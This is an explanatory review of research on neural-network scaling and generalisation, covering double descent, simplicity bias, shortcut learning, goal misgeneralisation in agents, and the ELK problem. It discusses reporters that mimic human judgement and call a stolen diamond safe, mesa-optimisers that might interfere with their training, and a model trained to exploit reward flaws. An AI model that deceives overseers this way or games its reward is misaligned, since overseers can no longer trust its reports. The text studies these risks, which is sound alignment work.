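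To explain the two descents, Hubinger imagined a learner that always picks the most probable hypothesis, given the data, from a set that keeps growing. At first the new hypotheses fit the data better. Once some of them fit perfectly, including the noise, the learner can improve only by finding hypotheses with a higher prior probability. He called this second stage "prior descent".

Hubinger saw this argument as a reason for concern about safety, although it sounds reassuring about overfitting. He considers mesa-optimisers, trained networks that themselves search for ways to reach a goal, to be simple, compressed policies. If larger networks find simpler solutions, scaling up doesn't remove the pressure towards mesa-optimisers and may increase it. In the first post, he also wrote that a preference for simplicity favours simple proxies for the intended goal.

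### Objections to the argument

The first comment under the post points out that double descent only appears when training continues far longer than necessary. Engineers often use early stopping, ending training when the error on held-back examples stops improving, and larger models then do steadily better with no peak. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of Nakkiran's paper, likewise describes the effect as appearing without early stopping or regularisation. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) adds that double descent generally doesn't show up in studies of how language models improve with size.

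Many networks also never reach the region that Hubinger's argument covers. Belkin and colleagues expected a classifier to reach the threshold for fitting its training data when it has about as many parameters as training examples multiplied by classes. For ImageNet, with about a million images in a thousand classes, that is about a billion parameters, more than many ImageNet networks had. Language models trained on 20 or more tokens per parameter are probably also below the threshold. Larger networks might still find simpler solutions below it, but double descent isn't evidence that they do, because a lower test error in a network that hasn't fitted its data may just reflect a better fit.

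Another commenter objected to the word "simple", which people in machine learning use both for smooth functions and for functions with short descriptions. A tall square wave has a short description but isn't smooth, and a random walk, which the commenter counted as smooth, has a long description. A penalty on large weights makes a function smoother without shortening its description, while rounding the weights to fewer digits does the opposite.

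This objection is serious because Belkin's evidence concerns norms and smoothness, whereas the case for mesa-optimisers concerns description length. Suppose a model has d features that are all copies of the same number x, and its weights must add up to 1. The norm is smallest, at 1/√d, when each feature has a weight of 1/d. Going from one feature to a hundred therefore cuts the norm from 1 to 0.1, even though the model still outputs x. Belkin's scaling for the number of features removes this effect, so his curves did become smoother, but smoother curves don't necessarily have shorter programs. The commenter added that even if SGD did favour short programs, it could favour ones that aren't mesa-optimisers, just as cats and dogs are both mammals but no cat is a dog.

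Another commenter questions whether mesa-optimisers are compressible in a neural network. An optimisation algorithm can be written as a short program because it repeats the same step many times. A basic feedforward network uses each weight once per input, so it would have to learn every repetition separately, in a different set of layers. A transformer, the design behind most language models, applies the same weights to every token, but in parallel, so one application doesn't receive the result of another. Recurrent networks do reuse their weights in sequence. So does a language model that writes out its reasoning, because each word it produces becomes input for the next. The objection therefore applies only to what such a model computes in a single pass.

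Another commenter asked whether double descent also occurs in the "posterior predictive", the Bayesian prediction that averages over all parameter settings in proportion to their probability given the data. If the test error of this prediction has no peak, the peak seen in trained networks may be a side effect of choosing a single solution.

*Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026) provides some evidence on this. Cheng and Spiegel trained convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 after replacing 20% of the labels with random ones. To approximate the Bayesian prediction, they averaged the predictions from eight runs of a variant of SGD with added noise, which keeps moving among good solutions. The networks trained with ordinary SGD showed the usual double-descent peak, but the average had no pronounced peak.

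They then made all the labels random. The best possible prediction then assigns each of the ten classes a probability of 10%, which gives a loss of ln 10, or 2.303. Near the threshold, the networks trained with SGD had an average loss of 8.659, while the averaged prediction scored 2.303. There was no pattern to find, so the peak can only reflect confident predictions based on noise. At least part of the second descent therefore seems to be a recovery from the bad solutions that SGD finds near the threshold. Eight runs only roughly approximate a full Bayesian average, though longer runs and smaller steps barely changed the results. Larger networks may still find simpler solutions, but the fall in test error after the peak is weaker evidence for this than Hubinger supposed.

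### What growth does under an idealised prior

The effect of growth alone can be calculated from the idealised prior that gives a mechanism of k bits a share of about 2^(−k). Suppose exactly two mechanisms fit the training data, an unintended one that needs 25 bits and the intended one, which needs 30. A network's size here means the length of the longest mechanism it can hold. Once the network can hold both, the odds are 2^(−25) to 2^(−30), or 32 to 1, against the intended one. The table gives the chance of the intended mechanism, both for these lengths and with the two lengths swapped.

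| Longest mechanism the network can hold | Intended 30 bits, unintended 25 | Intended 25 bits, unintended 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 bits | Neither exists | Neither exists |
| 25 to 29 bits | 0% | 100% |
| 30 bits or more | 3% | 97% |

In the first case, growing the network past 30 bits makes the intended behaviour possible but still unlikely. In the second, it makes an unintended alternative possible, but that alternative is just as unlikely. Growing the network from 30 bits to 30 billion changes neither result, because it adds options without changing the relative odds of the existing ones.

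These odds change if the designers add an example on which the two mechanisms disagree, because the unintended one no longer fits the data. In the first case, a network that can hold only 29 bits then has no solution, while every network of 30 bits or more finds the intended mechanism. Larger size helps here, but only because the new example has ruled out the shorter mechanism.

The unintended mechanism may also fit the new example by storing it as an exception. If each exception adds two bits, three of them raise the mechanism's length from 25 bits to 31, and the odds become 2 to 1 in favour of the intended mechanism. A few exceptions can therefore be enough to favour the intended mechanism when the two lengths are close, but many more are needed when the unintended mechanism is much shorter.

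The calculation leaves out other rivals that become possible as the network grows. Suppose the intended mechanism needs 25 bits, and 1,024 unintended mechanisms of 35 bits also fit the data. Each has 1/1,024 of the intended mechanism's share, so together they match it. With the 30-bit rival still present, growing the network from 34 bits to 35 would lower the chance of the intended mechanism from 97% to about 49%, although its odds against any single rival would stay the same. As in the memory example, though, new mechanisms can't keep adding weight at this rate indefinitely.

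### Where real networks depart from the model

In a real network, a 30-bit mechanism doesn't become available at a fixed point. A wider network may have more ways to build one mechanism than another, which would change their relative shares. The strength of the simplicity bias can also vary with network size. If a mechanism's share is 2^(−ak), where a measures the strength of the bias, the odds in the example are 2^(5a) to 1, which is about 6 to 1 when a is 0.5, 32 to 1 when a is 1, and 1,024 to 1 when a is 2. A stronger bias makes the simpler behaviour more likely, whether or not it is the intended one.

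Wilson believes that this preference does get stronger as networks grow. He cites work by Maddox and colleagues on "effective dimensionality", roughly the number of directions in parameter space in which a small move noticeably raises the loss. This number rises as networks approach the interpolation threshold and falls beyond it, so the data can determine fewer parameters in a larger network, and one can then store the trained network in less memory. Wilson also cites Goldblum and colleagues, who found that larger language models generate sequences of lower complexity.

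Wilson's explanation is that flat solutions, whose parameters can change without raising the loss much, take up a larger share of parameter space in larger networks. Unlike the idealised prior, this makes the odds depend on network size. He still considers it an open question why larger models have a stronger bias towards compression, and he acknowledges that flatter solutions don't always generalise better. The evidence he cites mostly compares solutions that generalise with solutions that overfit, and doesn't compare two mechanisms that both do well on ordinary test data, such as "go to the coin" and "go right".

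Depth can also change the bias in either direction, as the experiments with ReLU and tanh networks showed. In their supplementary notes, Mingard and colleagues suggest that double descent is a sign that critical sizes, which differ from problem to problem, can significantly alter the architecture's bias. They also cite work that links more feature learning to simpler functions. Batch size can shift test accuracy by up to five percentage points, and an effect that large could determine which of two mechanisms a network learns when their lengths differ by only a few bits.

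### When a larger network relies on the wrong cue

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found a case in which larger networks did better on average but worse on the examples that revealed whether they relied on a spurious cue, one that usually goes with the right answer without determining it. One task was to tell blond from non-blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Few of the blond people in the training data were men, so gender was a spurious cue. In a second dataset, Waterbirds, the cue was the background, since most waterbirds appeared against water and most landbirds against land.

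The researchers divided each dataset into four groups, one for each combination of label and cue, and recorded the error on the group where the model did worst. During training they gave the smaller groups more weight, so that all four counted equally.

| Dataset | Model | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | Smallest network, 12.4% worst-group training error | 25.6% |
| Hair colour | Large networks, zero training error | Over 60% |
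| Waterbirds | 90 random features, 17.7% worst-group training error | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Large models, zero training error | 42.4% at best |

The large models had fitted the minority examples perfectly in training, but they seem to have memorised them one at a time while using the spurious cue for everything else. A small model lacks the capacity to memorise them, and because minority examples are given extra weight, errors on them greatly increase its training loss, so it has to use the features that work for every group.

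An artificial dataset helps to explain why the large models memorised examples. Each of its 3,000 examples had a clear spurious cue, which matched the label 90% of the time, and noisy "core" features that reflected the label itself. The best guess from the core features alone is wrong on about 480 examples (16%), while the cue is wrong only on the 300 minority examples. A model that relies on the cue therefore has fewer examples to memorise. With groups of equal size, the cue would be wrong on 1,500 examples, and Sagawa and colleagues found that the largest models then had the lowest worst-group error. Increasing model size also helped again when the cue was removed.

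They proved a version of this result for a linear classifier with extra noise features that it can use for memorising. When there are at least 2,000 majority examples for every minority example and the cue is much clearer than the core feature, a sufficiently large model gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong. Under similar conditions, a model with no noise features gets less than a quarter wrong. Training the large model selects the solution with the smallest norm, and each memorised example adds to the norm. In this setting, the preference for a small norm, which Belkin and colleagues credited with the second descent, leads the model to rely on the cue instead of the core feature.

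The proof also explains why the extra weight on minority examples stopped working. Once a model is large enough to separate all the training examples, training converges on the same solution whatever their weights. Discarding majority examples until all the groups were the same size worked much better. On the hair-colour task this left 3.4% of the data, but a large network trained on that subset had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network trained on all the data had errors of 25.6% and 11.3%.

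In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, the effect of size depended on how rare the minority groups were and how clear the spurious cue was, so the results don't show that larger networks always rely more on such cues. Without the extra weight on minority examples, networks of every size had high worst-group error. Sagawa and colleagues also cite other studies in which larger models coped better with some changes in the type of input.

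Later theory covers ordinary training without any extra weights. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) measures how much a model relies on a cue by pairing the cue with an unrelated main object, for example by putting a truck in front of the blue background from a photograph of a boat. It then calculates the covariance C between the model's output and the original label, "boat". If the model ignores the background, C is zero.

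In linear regression with enough data and no penalty on large weights, C is zero on average. Adding a penalty usually improves ordinary test error but makes C positive. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty with the lowest test error lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance on the cue. An engineer who tunes the model on ordinary test data will therefore end up with a model that relies somewhat on the background. They also prove that a model with many random features behaves like linear regression with a penalty that depends on the number of features. Changing the model's size can therefore change this reliance even if nobody adds a penalty.

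They also use C to derive a lower bound on error out of distribution. If outputs and correct answers both have mean 0 and variance 1, the squared error on inputs whose object and background are unrelated is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²). With C = 0.6, the bound is 0.4. For comparison, a model that always answers 0 has an error of 1.

### What the newer bounds prove

Since 2025, researchers have also used generalisation bounds to argue that larger models generalise better. Wilson's main example replaces the number of functions a network can express with the description length K of the function it actually learned. With probability at least 1 − δ, and for losses between 0 and 1,

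expected error ≤ training error + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)]

where n is the number of training examples. A network with billions of parameters can have a strong guarantee if it fits the data and compresses well. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, apply similar reasoning to language models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. They bound the gap between a model's loss on its training text and its expected loss if each token were redrawn given the same preceding text. The bound depends on the number of parameters per token, how much the loss varies between tokens, and how much the loss rises when the parameters are stored at lower precision. The first stays constant as models grow, and the other two shrink. With typical values,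 the bound allows an expected loss about 1.8 nats per token above a training loss of about 2, while random guessing would give a loss of about 11.

Finzi and colleagues also estimate how much information a model absorbs from its training text. In their method, a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender compresses each token with its current model and transmits it, and then both models train on that token. As the models improve, the tokens take fewer bits to send. The total number of bits sent, minus the number needed to compress the same text with the finished model, is an approximate upper limit on the information in that model. For the Pythia family of language models, this limit grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. A model a hundred times larger, trained on a hundred times more text, would have a limit only ten times higher.

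By this measure, larger language models are simpler relative to their training data, but their total information can still grow. Hubinger's claim was about larger networks trained on the same data, so the two don't conflict. But developers usually add data when they scale up, and the language-model result gives no reason to expect the larger model to then be simpler in absolute terms. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't explain why models absorb so little information.

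Not every generalisation bound improves with model size. Cheng and Spiegel split the excess test loss into four terms, one of which cannot shrink when a model becomes able to express more functions. That term measures the worst case over those functions and gives no extra weight to simple ones. Wilson's bound, by contrast, is lower when the model has learned a function with a short description.

None of these bounds distinguishes an intended mechanism from an unintended one that does equally well on the training distribution. With 10,000 training examples, no training errors and 95% confidence, Wilson's formula limits the error to 3.2% for the 25-bit mechanism and 3.4% for the 30-bit mechanism. Both limits are correct because both mechanisms do well on new inputs of the same kind as the training data, but the limits don't cover inputs of a different kind.

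## 2020–2022: why the simplest solution may not be the intended one

### A ranking by length

Unlike the generalisation bounds, a simplicity prior can distinguish between two mechanisms that both do well on ordinary test data, because it gives the shorter one more weight. But the designers' wishes affect this weighting only through the training data. In the earlier example, the prior favoured the 25-bit mechanism over the 30-bit one by 32 to 1, regardless of which one the designers wanted.

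A bias towards simple solutions therefore helps only if the intended solution is among the simplest that fit the training data. It usually is when the alternatives are memorised lists of labels, since a rule for recognising handwritten digits takes far fewer bits than a long enough list of stored answers. But there is no general reason to expect this when the alternatives are other rules that also work on new examples. Between 2020 and 2022, several groups published cases in which a network learned an easier rule instead of the intended one.

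### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on the training data and on test data of the same kind but fails on data of a different kind. The intended rule works on all three.

In their demonstration, a three-layer fully connected network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star in the training pictures was in the top right or bottom left, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. At least three features separated the stars from the moons: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers changed the positions, it did no better than guessing, so it had learned to classify by position.

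Most people would call shape the obvious rule. Position is a little awkward because one has to combine left or right with top or bottom, as in XOR, and neither is enough alone. But a fully connected network has separate weights for every pixel, which makes position easy to use and forces the network to learn a shape separately in each place. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this design would prevent the shortcut. The easiest rule for a network therefore depends on its architecture and may not be the one a person would find simplest.

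They collect many similar cases from other research. One network recognised cows on grass but not on a beach. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but did much worse on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and to combine this with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

Geirhos and colleagues argue that larger datasets rarely remove opportunities for shortcuts. Cows tend to stand on grass, so most additional photographs of cows will also show grass. They also think that the usual loss function for classification encourages networks to stop learning once they have found one simple predictor that works. Their survey shows that many apparently unrelated failures involve shortcuts. We can't infer from it how often networks take shortcuts, or whether larger networks do so more often, because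 the survey's cases were selected for being failures.

### One simple feature against 249 complex ones

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measured the preference for simple features directly, using datasets built so that the simplicity of each feature was known. Each feature is a number. For the simplest kind, one class has positive values and the other has negative values, so a single cut separates them. For a "5-slab" feature, the two classes alternate across five bands, so separating them takes four cuts. The main dataset had one simple feature and 49 features with five bands, and any one of the 50 was enough to classify every example correctly.

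After training, the researchers shuffled the values of chosen features among the examples to break the link between those features and the labels. When they shuffled the simple feature, the networks' accuracy fell to chance. Shuffling all the complex features at once changed neither the accuracy nor the scores that the networks computed before choosing a class. This was still true with 249 complex features, one simple one and a hidden layer of 2,000 units. The networks reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the simple feature, so they could learn the complex ones.

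They repeated the test with pictures that placed a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class combined the digit 0 with a car, and the other combined the digit 1 with a truck. Four standard image-recognition networks all relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them could classify the vehicles alone with 95.4% accuracy. The digit correctly identifies the class in this dataset, so if the designers had wanted a digit classifier, the same bias would have given them one.

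In another dataset, the simple feature allowed only 95% accuracy while every complex feature allowed 100%, but networks with one or two hidden layers of 100, 200 or 300 units still relied on the simple one. Their accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.9% on the test examples and between 98.4% and 99.9% on the training examples, so they had probably memorised many of the training examples they couldn't classify using the simple feature. Sagawa and colleagues found something similar with spurious cues.

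Tripling the width made no clear difference in that experiment, which covers only a narrow range of sizes. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer, trained on data with one simple feature, one three-band feature and many noise features. The weights on the simple feature grow during training, while those on the three-band feature hardly change. The proof covers overparameterised networks, so extra capacity alone doesn't make a network use the more complex feature.

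These datasets are artificial, and the researchers hypothesise that spurious features in real data are simple in the same sense. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) observed that earlier demonstrations lacked a general definition of a "feature" and relied on partly artificial data. They gave a rigorous definition and established the bias for networks with one hidden layer. This strengthens the evidence for the effect in small networks, but it doesn't show how strong the effect is in a large language model.

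### Agents that learn an easier goal

In CoinRun, going right was apparently easier to learn than going to the coin. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an unintended goal might be easier to learn because it depends on simpler features or provides more frequent feedback. Evolution, for example, selected people for leaving descendants, but people care a great deal about food, which matters every day.

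Another agent, trained in mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the upper right corner, went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. A different maze agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape. Whether it generalised as intended depends on whether its designer wanted it to seek yellow objects or lines.

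A third agent needed keys to open chests and received a reward only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and took time to fetch.

Shah, Varma and colleagues found a similar effect in a much larger network, the language model Gopher. Their prompt contained ten worked examples in which the model asked a user for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. Gopher correctly asked one question when there was one unknown and three when there were three. When there were none, it still asked something before answering, such as what the number 6 was. The ten examples fitted both "ask for whatever is missing" and "always ask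 at least one question". Gopher's size did not prevent the mistake, but the experiment did not compare it with a smaller model. The experiment is also weak evidence about what training favours, because the prompt did not change the network's parameters.

In most of these experiments, researchers varied the training environment but not the network's size, and greater variety usually helped. The problem was first shown in small agents, but it has remained a concern since. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that a system could have both a badly specified goal and a wrong generalisation of it. In 2022 there was less evidence of the problem in large deployed models. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* discusses the possibility that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, answered harmful questions because it had learned the wrong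 goal from correct rewards, but describes this as speculative.

### When the simpler solution fits the data worse

In some of these cases the training data contained evidence against the unintended goal. In a game designed by Shah, Varma and colleagues, an agent collects apples for reward and picks up shields to protect itself from monsters. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps almost always had monsters around them during training. In longer episodes they destroyed the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Their training had rewarded apples and not shields, but a strong preference for shields had reduced their reward only slightly. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps met situations without monsters and behaved correctly. The maze agent of Langosco and colleagues likewise kept heading for the corner even though the cheese had only been somewhere near the corner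 during training.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, offer a mathematical account of how this can happen. They use singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many parameter settings can do the same job. For a region of parameter space around a solution, the negative logarithm of its probability after n training examples is approximately

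nL + λ ln n

apart from smaller terms and a constant that is the same for every region. L is the solution's average loss on the training data. λ, the local learning coefficient, measures its complexity and is lower when the loss stays low over a broad region. A solution with a smaller total is more probable.

Suppose the intended solution's loss is lower by 0.001 but its λ is higher by 10. Its accuracy advantage, 0.001n, is smaller than its complexity penalty, 10 ln n, until n reaches about 117,000, so the simpler, less accurate solution is more probable up to that point. After that the intended solution is more probable, because n grows much faster than ln n.

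If the two solutions fit the training data equally well, the odds in favour of the simpler one grow roughly as n raised to the difference in λ. With a difference of 2, going from a thousand examples to a million multiplies the odds by a million. In the example of a computer's memory, extra data of the same kind did not change the odds between two programs that fit equally well. With continuous parameters, the odds change because more data require a solution to be more precise, which shrinks the region around a complex solution faster than the region around a simple one.

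Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that SGD may not find the parameters that are most probable in this sense. They also describe competition between a simple misaligned solution and a complex aligned one as a possibility, and do not measure λ for an actual pair of such solutions.

### The translator and the simulator

The objection so far is that size doesn't necessarily help. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, gives a reason why it could hurt. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault.

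One part of the system, the predictor, receives a camera's view of the vault and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. The system then looks for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some actions keep the diamond safe. Others might replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look equally good. The predictor must somehow represent the tampering to predict that video correctly, so its designers would like to ask it whether the diamond is still in the vault.

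They therefore attach a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. They train it on simple situations where people are sure of the right answers. Two very different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator finds whatever in the predictor's state corresponds to "the diamond is in the room" and reports it. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the predicted video and reports that. The two give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened. When a plan is good enough to fool people, the translator reports the theft, but the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

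Mistakes in the training answers favour the simulator, because it reproduces them and the translator doesn't. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a strict version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an agent robustly capable if it acts optimally, by the standard used in training, after any change to its environment. If the evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favour any robustly capable agent over another may still produce the simulator.

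Real networks aren't optimal in every possible environment, so the first result doesn't show that a few wrong labels will make actual training fail. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge* similarly argues that rewards strengthen whichever internal computations produced the rewarded answers, so flawed rewards alone don't show that the network will learn to exploit the flaws. As for the second result, a training process with a simplicity bias will tend to pick the simpler reporter rather than being equally likely to pick either, so we need to know which one is simpler.

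### Why translation may get harder as the network grows

The translator seems simpler at first, because it only has to specify where each human concept appears in a model that the predictor has already built. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world and a procedure for reasoning with it.

But the simulator's length depends on how complicated human understanding is, which doesn't change when the engineers train a larger predictor, whereas the translator's length depends on the predictor. Christiano and colleagues imagine asking how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents the room as a collection of solid objects, translating its state into a number of people may be fairly easy. If it represents molecules, atoms or physical fields, the translator needs further steps to count the people.

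This could reverse the odds. As an invented example, suppose the simulator always needs 500 bits. The translator needs 200 bits when the predictor represents solid objects and 120 more for each of the three deeper levels, so it needs 560 bits when the predictor represents fields. Under the idealised prior, the odds are 2³⁰⁰ to 1 in favour of the translator at the level of solid objects, and 2⁶⁰ to 1 against it at the level of fields. In the earlier calculation, growth never changed the odds between two mechanisms because their lengths were fixed. Here the translator has to read the rest of the network, so its length can change with the network's size.

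How worrying this is depends on how likely such a predictor is, which Christiano and colleagues didn't try to estimate. They reject a training method if they can describe any possible situation where it fails. They admit that the physics example isn't very realistic and couldn't continue indefinitely, since the physical world has only finite complexity. They worry more about large networks whose internal concepts don't match human ones at any level of detail. They thought it plausible that translation was already complicated for the networks of 2021.

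### Penalties on length and computation

A designer might add a penalty to the training loss to make the reporter learn to translate. A penalty on length works only while the translator is shorter than the simulator, and it favours the simulator once the translator is longer. Training a separate reporter for one narrow type of question should help, because the translator then needs only a few concepts while the simulator still needs most of its model of human reasoning. But if the predictor is large and strange enough, translating even one concept could take more bits than describing the whole model of human reasoning.

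A penalty on computation looks more promising. The predictor has already computed what is happening in the vault, so the translator can reuse this work, while the simulator has to simulate a person's reasoning from the video every time. But reading the answer from the predictor could also take a lot of computation. If the predictor contains 10¹³ variables, the translator may have to combine a great many of them, while the computation needed to simulate a person's reasoning might stay the same.

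The simulator sometimes needs a lot of computation, because some problems, such as decrypting a message without its key, are extremely hard. But the predictor may not be able to solve such a problem either, and then the translator can't give a better answer. The penalty favours the translator only if the training questions include problems that take the simulator a lot of computation but that the predictor has already solved. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that such a dataset exists, and they considered this one of the more hopeful directions.

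They also considered penalising a reporter for waiting until the predictor has computed the final video, because the simulator seems to need the video, while the translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out what happens to the diamond. But suppose a robber disables the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is disabled, a reporter can conclude that people will believe the diamond is safe, before the predictor has worked out whether the robber takes it. A reporter that answers "safe" on this basis is faster than an honest one.

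Later proposals had similar problems. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A simulator could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the explanations that fit the video. If a simulator is much simpler and faster than a translator, this modified simulator is too.

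None of these counterexamples proves that the problem has no solution. Christiano put the chance of solving it in the worst case at perhaps 50%, and the three researchers were no longer sure that it contained a fundamental difficulty. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so they don't settle whether translation gets harder with size.

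### The case that human concepts are easy to find

The argument about growth assumes that a more capable network represents the world in ways further and further from ours. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has proposed the opposite, which he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but to predict how it affects things some distance away, one mostly needs its temperature, pressure and volume. Wentworth expects that most of the world can be summarised this way, and that very different learners will discover the same summaries because they are useful for prediction. If he is right, "tree", "diamond" and "person" are features of the world that any capable predictor has reason to represent, and human languages have words for them for the same reason.

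If this is right, a better predictor may be easier to translate, because it represents these concepts more cleanly. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite Huh and colleagues to support the view that learned structures reflect properties of the world and aren't just accidents of particular models, but cite Chughtai and colleagues as a reason for caution. Christiano and colleagues, too, found it plausible at first sight that translation would be the most natural way for a network to answer questions.

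The translator could have a much shorter description than the simulator. If the predictor has a single variable for "the diamond is in the room", the translator only has to identify that variable. Picking one item out of N takes log₂ N bits, which is about 20 bits for a million variables and 43 bits for 10¹³. Each tenfold increase in the number of variables adds only 3.3 bits. Even if a concept requires a combination of five variables, identifying them among 10¹³ takes at most 216 bits, plus a rule for combining them. The simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning if it has to be built from scratch.

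The same reasoning applies to goals. Suppose an untrained agent would need 60 bits to recognise a coin and aim for it, but only 20 bits to go right. The idealised prior then favours going right by 2⁴⁰ to 1, or about a trillion to one. Now suppose a larger agent has already learned a million concepts, including both "coin" and "right-hand end", because they help it to predict what it will see. Turning either into a goal takes about 20 more bits, so the odds are even. The coin's complexity no longer counts against it as a goal, because the agent has already learned the concept. This is a reason for scale to help, and it may apply especially to language models, which learn many human concepts before anyone trains them to behave in a particular way.

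But even odds don't favour the intended goal. A model that has learned a million concepts can also use short pointers to specify most of the unintended goals that fit its training. The human simulator can be short for a similar reason. A language model trained to predict human writing already has to represent what people would say, so a simulator can point to that representation instead of containing its own model of human reasoning. Natural abstractions would make the translator short, but they might also make a model of human beliefs easy to find. The existence of a simple honest reporter therefore doesn't show that training will find it.

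### Evidence that could separate the two cases

Some results suggest that networks represent the truth in an accessible form. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites Kadavath and colleagues, who found that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that these estimates improve with scale. It also cites Burns and colleagues, who recovered information about whether statements are true from directions in a network's internal values, without using true/false labels. A direction is a weighted sum of those values, so reading it is a very simple form of translation. However, when people know the answer to a question, what is true and what people believe mostly coincide, so a direction that tracks one also tracks the other.

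A better test uses facts that the network has learned but that a person can't see by reading its output. *Split Personality Training* (2026) comes close to this. The researchers trained an "honest persona", a second mode of answering, and tested it on a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit invented flaws in its reward system. Outside observers couldn't recognise this behaviour from the output alone, but the persona detected it with 96% accuracy. In many cases it also admitted to the behaviour when activated on an empty conversation, which it had never been trained to do. The researchers accept that the persona relied partly on shortcuts, because another model had generated its training data. The result favours translation over a simulator limited to what people can see, at least for knowledge that people can easily describe.

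Testing the claim about scale would require running the same experiment on models of many sizes. Friedl and colleagues describe a suitable task, in which an agent learns to judge whether code is correct by training on examples that a human engineer has labelled accurately. The researchers could then plant faults too subtle for the engineer to notice and test the agent on that code. If Christiano and colleagues are right about growth, larger models trained on the same labels should at some point become more likely to give the answer the engineer would give. If human concepts are natural abstractions and training favours pointing to them, larger models should report more of the hidden faults.

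A small model might miss the faults because it can't detect them, so this comparison needs a check on ability. Researchers could separately measure whether each model's internal state contains the answer, and how many labelled examples they need to read it out. If that number falls or stays level as models grow, translation isn't getting harder. If it falls while the models' reports move towards the engineer's mistakes, translation is easy but training still produces simulation. These tests only work when somebody knows the right answer, so they can't directly cover concepts that people don't have, where Christiano and colleagues expect translation to be hardest.

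## 2023: the Boltzmann-brain analogy

Shortcuts and human simulators are a concern because they may be simpler than the intended mechanism. Another concern is that a large enough network can represent almost anything, including an agent that interferes with its own training. *Against Boltzmann mesaoptimizers*, posted on LessWrong on 30 January 2023 under the pseudonym porby, responds to this second concern with an analogy to Boltzmann brains in physics.

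### Order by chance

In the 1890s, the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann defended the view that the second law of thermodynamics, by which the entropy of a closed system never falls, is a matter of probability. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements share the same large-scale appearance. Gas spread through a box has far more arrangements than gas squeezed into one half of it, so random motion nearly always spreads the gas out. Very rarely, it concentrates the gas and entropy falls. The probability of a fluctuation that lowers the entropy by ΔS is proportional to e^(−ΔS), with entropy measured in units of Boltzmann's constant.

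Boltzmann's *Wissenschaftliche Abhandlungen* (1909) reprints an 1895 paper that ends with a proposed answer to why the world hasn't already reached equilibrium, the state of maximum entropy. Boltzmann credited the answer to his former assistant, Ignaz Schütz. If the universe as a whole is in equilibrium, a departure from equilibrium as large as the world we see is extremely unlikely in any one place. But the chance that one occurs somewhere grows with the size of the universe, and in a large enough universe it is no longer small.

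The astronomer Arthur Eddington pointed out in 1931 the flaw that small fluctuations are exponentially more common than large ones, as Carroll (2017) recounts in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*. If ten molecules move independently around a box, they are all in the left half once in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, observations, and all in the leftmost quarter once in 4¹⁰, or about a million. So if we find all ten in the left half, they most likely just drifted there from the rest of the box rather than spreading out from a tighter cluster. Norton, in *You are not a Boltzmann Brain*, considers an ordinary volume of gas with about 10²⁴ molecules, where the probability of finding them all in the left half is (1/2) to the power of 10²⁴.

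Eddington applied this to Boltzmann's universe and argued that the most common fluctuations containing mathematical physicists are as disorderly as possible everywhere else. Richard Feynman later pointed out that if the universe were a fluctuation, we should find disorder whenever we look at a part of the world we haven't seen before. We find order instead, so he concluded that the universe is not a fluctuation and that its order comes from a much more orderly beginning.

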